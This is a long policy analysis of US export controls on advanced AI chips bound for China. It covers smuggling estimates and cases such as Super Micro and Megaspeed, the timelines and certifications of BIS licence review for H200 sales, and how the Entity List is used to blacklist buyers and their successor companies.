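The paper checks in the Super Micro case seem to have worked up to a point. Compliance staff noticed that Company-1 was buying more than its business explained, as they are meant to under the red-flag guidance, and stopped shipments. If the allegations are true, the checks failed when people with an interest in the sale supplied the answers and pushed for the goods to be released. More forms would not have helped much, but it might have helped to have a rule that only someone independent of the sales staff could lift a hold, using evidence from outside the customer.

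The local power company could have supplied such evidence. Megaspeed's imports work out at about $34,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips in more than 9,000 eight-chip servers, which together would draw over 90 megawatts before cooling. (The real figure depends on the models, but it would be large.)

The value of the on-site checks depended on what the visitors tested. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels is in effect checking more paperwork. A working server draws power and responds to commands, so a sample of machines running in racks is far better evidence than a warehouse of sealed cartons.

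Long storage is itself a reason to ask questions. If servers lose 2% of their value each month, a company that leaves $510 million of them in boxes loses about $10 million a month. Honest buyers sometimes have to wait for a building or a grid connection, but they should be able to show the contract for it.

Even a good inspection comes late. When the Commerce Department visited in December 2025, the servers from that spring had allegedly been in China for about seven months. BIS also has few people to make such visits. Inspections can block a buyer's next order and give prosecutors evidence, but they rarely recover chips.

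### How many chips reach China

No one has a direct count of smuggled chips. The available estimates measure different things over different periods:

| Source | Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro indictment | At least $510 million | Late April to mid-May 2025 | Alleged diversion by one network |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | Exports and attempted exports by one network |
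| Kondi | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments visible in trade records |
| Epoch AI | $3.2 billion | 2024 and 2025 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records |
| Financial Times | At least $1 billion | Three months in 2025 | Sales found through contracts and interviews |
| Grunewald and Fist | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 2024 | Estimate from public evidence |

The court figures are the best documented, but they cover only networks that investigators found. They are also hard to extrapolate. At the rate alleged for those weeks in spring 2025, Company-1 would have sent nearly $9 billion of servers to China in a year, more than three times what it bought in two years. Prosecutors singled out that period because the scheme had become "more brazen". The number of prosecutions is also a poor guide to the scale of smuggling, since it rises when the government assigns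 more investigators, whether or not smuggling has increased.

Kondi searched trade data for shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. This figure is also a lower bound, because the method misses nearly everyone who lied on their shipping forms. The study is useful because it shows that routes exist outside the few large networks in the news.

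The research group Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Importing the servers is generally legal in China, so a buyer there may declare them even if the exporter hid their destination. If all of the $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at $34,000 per chip, it would represent about 94,000 chips.

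That assumption is very uncertain. China records imports by country of origin, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in Chinese data as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian data as an export to Singapore. The tariff codes also cover ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but if these added 10%, they would explain only about $60 million of the gap. The comparison also misses servers that entered China undeclared, under another code or from another country, which makes the gap too small.

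The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. The figure may be too high, because black-market sellers may exaggerate their stock and servers offered by two brokers could be counted twice. But the Super Micro allegations, which came out eight months later and rest on different evidence, would alone account for about half the total. In response to the report, Nvidia said that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it supports only authorised products.

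The best-known estimate of the number of chips smuggled comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Their range for 2024 runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. They worked largely from public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much trade those reports missed, since journalists are more likely to write about large deals. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the median should not carry much weight by itself.

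At $34,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost nearly $5 billion. That one-year total exceeds the Malaysian gap over two years, which is possible because Malaysia is only one route. The lower end of the range looks too low, at least for 2025, because the $510 million alleged in the Super Micro case would buy about 15,000 chips, and that sum covers only one network over a few weeks.

Chip counts also don't account for differences in performance. A B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H100 or H200, so smuggling the same number of B200s delivers far more computing power. Chinese companies lawfully rent an estimated 670,000 to a million H100-equivalents, several times the 2024 median for smuggling. Now that large rentals need a licence, some of those customers may turn to smugglers, which would make the 2024 figures a poor guide to 2027.

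## Why case-by-case review is slow

Investigators usually reach a smuggling case after the chips have gone. A licence application lets officials ask who the buyer is before the chips ship, but their questions take time. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995, still sets the timetable, and the EAR repeat it. On paper, no application should take more than 90 days.

### One application from filing to decision

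Suppose an American server maker wants to send 2,500 servers, containing 20,000 H200s, to a cloud company in Shanghai. It applies through BIS's online system, naming every party and stating the quantity, value, classification and intended use. It attaches an end-use statement obtained through the Chinese Ministry of Commerce and the certifications required by the January 2026 policy.

BIS has nine days to check the file and refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that stays silent counts as having no objection. If everyone agrees, BIS can issue the licence by about day 39. If they don't, the case can climb through three committees:

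| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Departmental review | Defense, State and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any of the departments | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
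| Time to appeal | Any of the departments | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet members, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | Any of the departments | 5 | 90 |

The exporter can't appeal its own case to a higher level. Only a department can, and a Senate-confirmed official has to make the appeal in writing, so most disagreements end in the lower committees.

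A lot of waiting doesn't count towards the 90 days. The clock stops while the exporter answers a department's request for more information, and while American officials check the buyer in person or seek assurances from a foreign government. It also stops when the exporter agrees to a delay, as exporters hoping for a favourable answer often do.

In the Shanghai case, a department might ask for the names of the cloud company's largest customers and wait 45 days for the reply. A visit to the data centre might take another 60 days. The official count excludes both waits, so if BIS then decided on day 85, every official would have met the deadline even though 190 days had passed since filing.

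BIS can also return an application without action, for instance because it is incomplete. The exporter then has to file again, and the review period starts over. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must say why and give the exporter 20 days to respond.

An exporter doesn't get a licence by default when the 90-day deadline passes, and it can rarely take BIS to court. The deadlines mainly stop one department from blocking another by doing nothing.

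### What an H200 exporter must certify

Most of the evidence in an H200 application comes from the certifications that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January. Officials can check some of them against records, but others are predictions.

| Certification | What the exporter supplies | Checkable or a prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| US supply: no American order will wait longer | Stock and order data | Existing orders are checkable; future orders are a prediction |
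| Foundry capacity: the sale takes no factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users | Supporting data | Prediction |
| Volume: China and Macau receive no more than half of what American customers have received | Shipment totals since the product's launch | Checkable |
| No weapons, military or military-intelligence use, and no blacklisted party | The exporter's confirmation | Present parties are checkable; later use is a prediction |
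| Customer screening | The buyer's written procedures | The document is checkable; whether staff will follow it is a prediction |
| Remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran | A list of names | Names are checkable; whether others will log in is a prediction |
| Model weights: no transfer to undisclosed users without permission | The buyer's assurance | Prediction |
| Physical security | A description of the site | Checkable by a visit |
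| Independent testing | An American laboratory's report on samples from every shipment | Checkable |

The volume limit is the easiest to apply. BIS measures volume in total processing performance, but the exporter can count chips instead because it is comparing shipments of a single product. If a company has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it may send up to 400,000 to China and Macau.

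The foundry certification is much harder, because it depends on what a factory would have made without the Chinese order. The rule gives no method for working this out, so *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the American think tank IFP, proposed one. The method treats chips already in stock separately from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock to China would deprive American buyers of chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory in late 2025, and recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter. However, Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the US ran from $30,000 to $34,000. By IFP's test, a sale to China diverts supply if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price but couldn't get them.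 Outsiders can't tell whether such a customer exists, because large buyers negotiate prices privately.

IFP considers it almost certain that new H200 production would displace production of the more powerful B200, because both chips use the same type of memory stack and suppliers had sold out for 2026. It estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. The H200s would provide 1.58 billion TPP, while the delayed B200s would have provided 2.7 billion, about 1.7 times as much. The estimate assumes that suppliers can't make any more of this memory, which is roughly right for a few months but less so over several years.

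Two competent officials could read the same file and disagree about this reasoning. One who accepts it should refuse almost any licence for newly made H200s. The other might reply that Nvidia reserved the memory for the H200 long ago and couldn't quickly use it elsewhere.

An exporter may also promise to supply the certification before shipping instead of attaching it to the application, so officials can approve a sale before any laboratory has tested a chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

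BIS expected the 100 extra applications a year to add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but it isn't enough to collect a Shanghai cloud company's customer list.

### Processing times and the backlog

Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Congress that the agency took an average of about 43 days per application in 2022, but about 77 days for applications involving China. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and refused about 2% of them. At that rate, roughly 4,000 applications would have been pending on a typical day (37,943 ÷ 365 × 38).

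In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were in limbo, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Thousands of pending applications were normal even in a good year, but many of these had stopped moving. Staff had left, and Reuters' sources said BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited his employees' contact with companies and other departments.

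In a more recent survey, from August 2026, the US-China Business Council asked its members, American companies that trade with China, about delayed licences. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that 82% of the firms said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already fill the orders stuck in review. These firms have an interest in saying so. Their answers also cover many kinds of goods, and while plenty of foreign suppliers could replace a pump, few could replace an H200.

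BIS has fewer than 600 employees, many of whom investigate violations or write rules rather than process licences. At the 2023 volume, it has to decide about 150 applications every working day. Congress gave it about $191 million for each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and $235 million for 2026. The extra money should help, but new licensing officers need time to learn the rules and the technology.

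A small shortfall in capacity can produce long waits. Suppose an office receives ten applications a week and decides eight. After 26 weeks, 52 are waiting, and a new one will wait six and a half weeks before anyone opens it. If managers instead assign a quarter of the staff to urgent chip cases from outside this queue, the office decides only six ordinary applications a week. After 26 weeks, 104 are waiting, and a new one will wait about 17 weeks.

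Hiring more staff doesn't clear such a queue at once. If the first office raised its output to 12 a week, it would need another 26 weeks to clear the backlog of 52. Average processing times can also hide a growing backlog because they count only finished cases, so an office that decides easy applications quickly and sets the hard ones aside will report a good average.

### H200 applications since December 2025

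On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China. On 19 December, before the new rules came out, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new policy on 13 January 2026, and its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) linked the policy to the president's announcement.

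The government also wanted a 25% share. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, describes this as a surcharge on every chip sold. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence. In January the president instead imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this class that enter the United States and then leave. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the new policy requires exporters to test them in the United States and ship them from there, which makes them subject to the tariff. At $27,000 per chip, the government would collect $6,750 on each, or about $506 million on 75,000 chips.

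Beijing then held up the sales too. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. By early March, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s and, according to IFP, had halted production while it waited for Chinese import approvals. It moved some factory capacity to its next generation of chips. In mid-March, Jensen Huang said Nvidia would restart production because the approvals had come through.

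By 11 May, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested. These figures are public only because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release the records on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

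The approvals covered about a quarter of the chips requested. The remaining 2.56 million aren't a count of refusals, because officials can approve a smaller quantity or leave an application pending. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists several of the larger approvals:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
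| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

The repeated figure of 75,000 chips looks like a limit on how many each buyer can get from each chipmaker, though the January policy doesn't set one. Tencent received approval for about a sixth of the H200s that Nvidia had requested for it.

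AMD's four approvals in the table total 300,000 chips. If they are all MI325Xs, the volume limit implies that AMD had already shipped at least 600,000 of them to American customers. That would be a lot for a model that AMD launched in late 2024 and started replacing within a year. A possible explanation is that the licences set upper limits that AMD can use only if it satisfies the certification before shipping.

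The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The same day, Reuters reported that three more Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, had received approval.

In August China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. However, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside mainland China. He put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which doesn't quite match the House records.

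This condition conflicts with American policy, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A company that follows Beijing's instruction may therefore need a different American licence, which it is unlikely to get.

By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. The day after the House released the records, ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for more limits on sales of Nvidia's older chips to China. Nearly a year after the president's announcement, the US government had approved far more chips for China than had arrived there.

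### An approval in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is a useful comparison because its government wanted the chips. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a plan for a huge AI data-centre campus there. A preliminary understanding between the two governments reportedly allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

BIS granted the first licences under the deal in October, for data centres that American companies would run. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a version of Nvidia's B300. G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements as a condition of the approval. It had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems under earlier American pressure.

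Six months had passed since the announcement, even though both leaders supported the sale. American officials worried that China might gain access to the chips, and also wanted to see progress on the Emirates' promised investments in the United States. G42's approval covers about 60% more computing power than Alibaba's 75,000 H200s, based on the B300's rating of 54,000 TPP.

### Where the time goes

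Companies often blame delays on BIS's lack of staff, which probably explains much of the delay for ordinary exporters. The November rule adds to the work by requiring licences for five more countries, and Bureaucracy Times questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce it.

A staff shortage explains less of the delay in H200 approvals, because officials reportedly gave them priority. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up these approvals. If so, other exporters may have waited longer.

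Asking for missing facts can hold up an application for months, but reviewers who don't ask may approve the wrong buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that two buyers BIS had cleared had empty offices or unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. The House committee also noted that Aivres, the former American arm of Inspur, appeared in several of Nvidia's applications, along with two lesser-known firms that the committee considered possible smuggling fronts. The committee relied on public reporting, which doesn't prove that the firms smuggled anything but gives reviewers good reason to ask questions.

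The departments can also disagree about the risk even when they agree on the facts. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) points out that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list is used for other laws and doesn't make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, so the approvals weren't necessarily unlawful. But the Defense Department, which keeps the list, also reviews the license applications. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the State Department was pressing for tougher conditions after Commerce had finished its analysis.

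Policy changes also cause delays. Nvidia filed its Tencent application 25 days before BIS published the conditions the application would have to meet. An official who expects a new rule next month has a reason to put off a difficult application, since a decision made today may soon look like a mistake. Since May 2025, BIS has stopped enforcing one major rule, suspended another and put a third into force while still taking comments on it. Its licensing officers have to apply the third rule, whose text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

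Delays caused by bargaining are different because a government may want them. Washington can use a pending licence to obtain a payment, an investment or a concession in trade talks. Beijing has similarly used its import approvals to protect demand for Chinese chips. More licensing officers wouldn't shorten these waits. For the H200, bargaining and Beijing's decisions seem to have mattered more than the size of BIS's staff, because most of the approved chips had still not shipped months after officials signed the licences.

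### One Chinese company, three arrangements

The review standard also depends on how a company gets its computing power. Suppose a Shanghai software firm that isn't on the Entity List wants to use 1,000 H200s, which is above the remote access rule's threshold.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm receives the chips in Shanghai, shipped from the United States | Case-by-case review with the January certifications; otherwise presumption of denial | Same |
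| Its Malaysian subsidiary receives them | Presumption of denial, because the parent is in China | Same, and Malaysia now also requires a licence as a destination |
| It rents them from a Malaysian-owned data centre | No licence for the rental, and generally none for the data centre to buy the chips | Case-by-case review of the chips' use, as well as a licence for Malaysia as a destination |

The November rule left the standards for the first two arrangements alone and created one for the third.

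Oddly, the firm faces the strictest standard in the middle row, where it owns the chips in Malaysia, even though American officials could inspect them more easily there than in Shanghai. This may be because the January policy was a deal about exports to China, with a tariff and American testing attached, and nobody made a similar deal for subsidiaries. BIS may also want to discourage Chinese companies from building a large network of data centres abroad. But a firm that wants to follow the rules could reasonably conclude that American officials would prefer it to put the chips in China.

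Until BIS issued its May 2026 guidance, exporters couldn't be sure whether the subsidiary needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole.

### Is the discretion worth the delay?

The main defence of case-by-case review is that no fixed rule can anticipate every buyer. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fit just inside published limits, but an exporter can't design a chip to get around an official who can consider the whole transaction. Officials can also use intelligence they couldn't put in a regulation, and can attach conditions to a sale instead of refusing it.

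The H200 approvals show some of this flexibility. Officials could allow Tencent 75,000 H200s, rather than all 445,000 or none, and watch where those went before allowing more. The Commerce Department defends the January policy by pointing out that exporters must meet significant extra security requirements to escape the presumption of denial. Decisions under the old presumption were faster and more predictable, but only because officials denied nearly every application.

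Exporters can still object to how BIS uses its discretion. A small company selling laboratory equipment can't keep lawyers on a file for six months or take its case to the president, as Nvidia can, and its customer may buy from a German or Chinese competitor in the meantime. Confidentiality makes this worse because companies can't study earlier decisions to learn what officials will accept. If BIS did have a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer from each supplier, publishing it would have avoided the need to review a request for 445,000.

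Discretion lets political leaders hurry a review as well as delay it. Officials have approved companies with empty offices, even though an address is about the easiest thing in an application to check. This weakens the claim that slow decisions are careful. The foundry certification is harder to check, because officials must estimate how a Taiwanese factory would have used its capacity without the Chinese order.

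## How uncertain cases end in blacklisting

A licence decision covers only one application, so BIS has to blacklist a buyer to stop every seller at once. If officials refuse to let a Texas server maker supply a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur because nobody can establish who owns the company, a second server maker can still try to supply it. Licence files are confidential, so the second seller may never learn of the refusal. For advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, this is less of a problem than it used to be, because every seller now needs a licence and the same officials see all the applications. But if the company wants its chips in Norway, or wants workstation cards and network switches that need no licence, it can still order them from another seller.

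### Four ways to restrict a company

| Instrument | What BIS needs | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that a foreign party acts against US interests, or may well do so | Anyone sending that party goods covered by the entry | The agencies vote to remove the party |
| Unverified List | A failed attempt to confirm that a foreign party is genuine | The same sellers, though many sales can continue | BIS completes a check |
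| Letter saying that a licence is needed | A risk of a restricted use or of diversion | Only the company that receives it | BIS withdraws or replaces it |
| Temporary denial order | Evidence that a violation is imminent | Anyone supplying the named party, and the party itself | It expires after 180 days unless BIS renews it |

Most of the recent entries on the Entity List cover every item subject to the EAR. Suppliers therefore need a licence to send a listed company an American-made power cable as well as an H200, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

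The Unverified List is milder. A seller can still ship goods that need no licence if it first gets a signed statement from the buyer, but it cannot use most licence exceptions. For H200s bound for Shanghai, which need a licence anyway, the list is mainly a warning.

Letters are quick and usually confidential. BIS used them to restrict the H20 in April 2025, and in November 2024 it reportedly told TSMC by letter to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. A letter to one chipmaker leaves its competitors free to make the same sale until they get letters too.

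An official in BIS's enforcement branch can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company, although the company can appeal to an administrative law judge. Unlike an Entity List designation, a temporary denial order can name an American company.

### Who votes, and on what evidence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in 1997 to flag buyers that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). A later rule widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal (BIS, 2008).

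To blacklist a party, the government now needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Because a significant risk is enough, BIS can list a company that has never broken a rule. Officials who can't prove where a company's servers went may still be able to list it by showing such a risk.

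The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure for blacklisting a company. A committee chaired by Commerce, with officials from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. It must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating a proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company, and a tie goes to the same higher committees that settle disputed licences.

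Removing a company from the list takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it. A department that wants the company removed can appeal to the higher committees, where a majority is enough. The company can't make that appeal itself, so in practice it needs a supporter inside the government.

BIS gives no warning before it lists a company. When it listed the chip designer Sophgo, the restrictions applied from the day it published the rule, 16 January 2025. Suppliers could still deliver goods that were already on their way, but only until 18 February.

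### From a failed check to the Entity List

An October 2022 BIS enforcement memo set a timetable for companies that American officials can't visit. BIS first asks the host government to arrange the visit. If that government prevents it for 60 days, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

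If BIS asked on 1 March to visit a Shanghai data centre and the visit did not take place, the data centre would go on the Unverified List around 30 April and be proposed for blacklisting around 29 June. If the chair circulated the proposal at once, the committee would have to vote by 29 July, about five months after the request. The data centre's owner might have been willing to allow the visit throughout that time.

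The policy is harsh on such a company, but it seems to have persuaded Beijing to cooperate. By December 2022 the Chinese authorities had allowed enough visits for BIS to take about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List.

A company on the Unverified List can also be added to the Entity List for a different reason. BIS put the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC on the Unverified List on 7 October 2022. Ten weeks later it added YMTC to the Entity List, citing a risk that YMTC would pass goods to companies on that list, such as Huawei.

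### Sophgo

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024 after tracing the die in Huawei's processor to it. Sophgo said that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had sent TSMC a report to prove this.

Three months later, BIS listed 16 companies, Sophgo and others related to it, including two in Singapore. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the companies had supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, supplied Chinese public-security agencies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". Malay Mail (2025) described the chip as illegally built into the Huawei processor, but BIS didn't need to establish that to list the companies. BIS also gave all 16 a special marking that extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods.

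The listing came too late to recover the dies. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million of them and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies, so the stock could supply up to a million processors.

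### Zhipu

On the same day, BIS listed ten companies belonging to Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2025) was one sentence about advancing China's "military modernization" through AI research. BIS named no military customer and described no transaction.

Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a "factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, according to The Edge Malaysia. It released its GLM-4.5 model with downloadable weights in July 2025 and raised more than $500 million in its Hong Kong listing in January 2026.

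Zhipu couldn't lawfully import advanced AI chips without a licence even before it was blacklisted, and it could still rent them abroad afterwards, so at first the listing mostly affected other goods. The listing began to limit its chip purchases more in January 2026, because the new case-by-case review for H200s excluded sales involving a blacklisted party. This made Zhipu ineligible to buy chips that ByteDance could get approval for.

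The rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, which had been on the list since the late 1990s. BIS said the removals would help energy cooperation with India. A company's chance of removal can therefore depend on its government's relations with Washington as well as its own conduct.

### The truce with China

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher's analysis for CSIS, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). It added none from October 2025 until late November 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have made about eleven rounds of additions in that time.

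Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that Commerce had not published the decisions. The procedure allows this delay because a vote clears a listing for publication without setting a date. Reuters' sources said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions.

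The delay probably matters most for obscure companies. American suppliers can read about DeepSeek in the news but may know nothing about a small trading firm in Shenzhen. Reuters reported that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies as risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities, but had not listed them either. Exporters had earlier asked BIS to name more of the companies that worried it, and BIS agreed in its 2024 chip rules that doing so helps them comply.

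The fear of retaliation is reasonable. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added more than 60 companies to its list of Chinese military companies, bringing the total to 188, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). That list mainly affects defence contracts and is much weaker than the Entity List. Yet two weeks later, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including two rare-earth producers, and a ministry spokesperson gave the Pentagon's additions as the reason, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

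BIS has removed at least one Chinese company from its export blacklist during the truce. PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade* dates the removal to 10 November 2025, the day the suspension of the Affiliates Rule began. The timing suggests that the two events are connected but doesn't prove it.

A year later, both governments extended their truce measures by two months. China's measures include a pause on export controls against 16 American organisations and on separate restrictions against 11 others, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026).

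### The Megaspeed listing

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. These were the first additions since October 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). Two weeks later, prosecutors alleged that diversion had occurred.

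It can be hard to confirm who owns a company. In April 2026, Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, moved its registered address to a building in Singapore where, according to Liang, reporters found an interior design firm. Both companies have the same sole director, whose whereabouts are unclear. He has said that a US law firm will count all of Megaspeed's AI chips and check its compliance, which could answer the main question if outsiders can see the results.

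One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Listing Apex doesn't restrict Alibaba itself, which still had American approval to buy H200s. BIS listed the seven under Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand rather than China, which fits the reported policy of not provoking Beijing. A single listing during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive is little evidence that the freeze has ended.

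The listing makes it much harder for Megaspeed to get new servers, spare parts and American software. It doesn't disable the chips the company already has, but its effect should grow as machines fail.

### Customers who only resemble listed companies

Liang reports that BIS advises American companies that dealings "of any nature" with a listed party carry a red flag. The legal restriction is narrower. It covers goods, software and technology going to that party, and does not generally forbid renting it an office or buying its products.

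Many companies go further and avoid customers who aren't on the list. A distributor that earns 5% on a $100,000 order makes $5,000. The maximum civil penalty for supplying a listed party without a licence is about $375,000 for an order of that size, and the distributor can owe it even for an honest mistake. On those figures alone, it should refuse the order if it sees more than about a 1.3% chance of being penalised. BIS rarely imposes the maximum, but a mistake also brings lawyers' fees and damages the distributor's reputation.

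Inconsistent company names add to the uncertainty. BIS's explanation of the Sophgo listing refers to "Chengdu Suanfeng Technology", while the list entry reads "Chengdu Suanze Technology". The entry counts legally, but a cautious supplier will avoid companies with either name.

The best-documented examples of innocent customers losing service come from financial sanctions, where companies use similar screening software and face similar penalties:

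- **Sellers:** In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report suggested that he might be on the Treasury's sanctions list. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. It had put similar alerts on the files of more than 8,000 people.
- **Banks:** In 2024, after Washington threatened foreign banks with sanctions for helping Russia's arms industry, Chinese banks delayed or returned payments from Russian importers that were not under sanctions, including payments for ordinary goods.
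- **Cloud companies:** In December 2018 the messaging service Slack closed the accounts of people who lived elsewhere but had connected from Iran on a visit. It later apologised.

Evidence from the AI trade is thinner. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated, although no export rule required it. Its stated reasons included national security, so it was not acting only out of fear of a penalty. Some of this caution is also justified. TSMC reportedly cut off PowerAir, a small Singapore customer, in early January 2025, and BIS added both PowerAir and Sophgo to the Entity List later that month.

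### Successor companies

A listed company can change its name, or its managers can start another company, much faster than a committee can vote. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco took an apparently unrelated name in 2022 and another in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time.

Some successors become large businesses. BIS listed the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019. Within about six months, former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to a New York Times investigation. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after it started. Until then, a supplier that checked only the list would have found nothing wrong with Nettrix.

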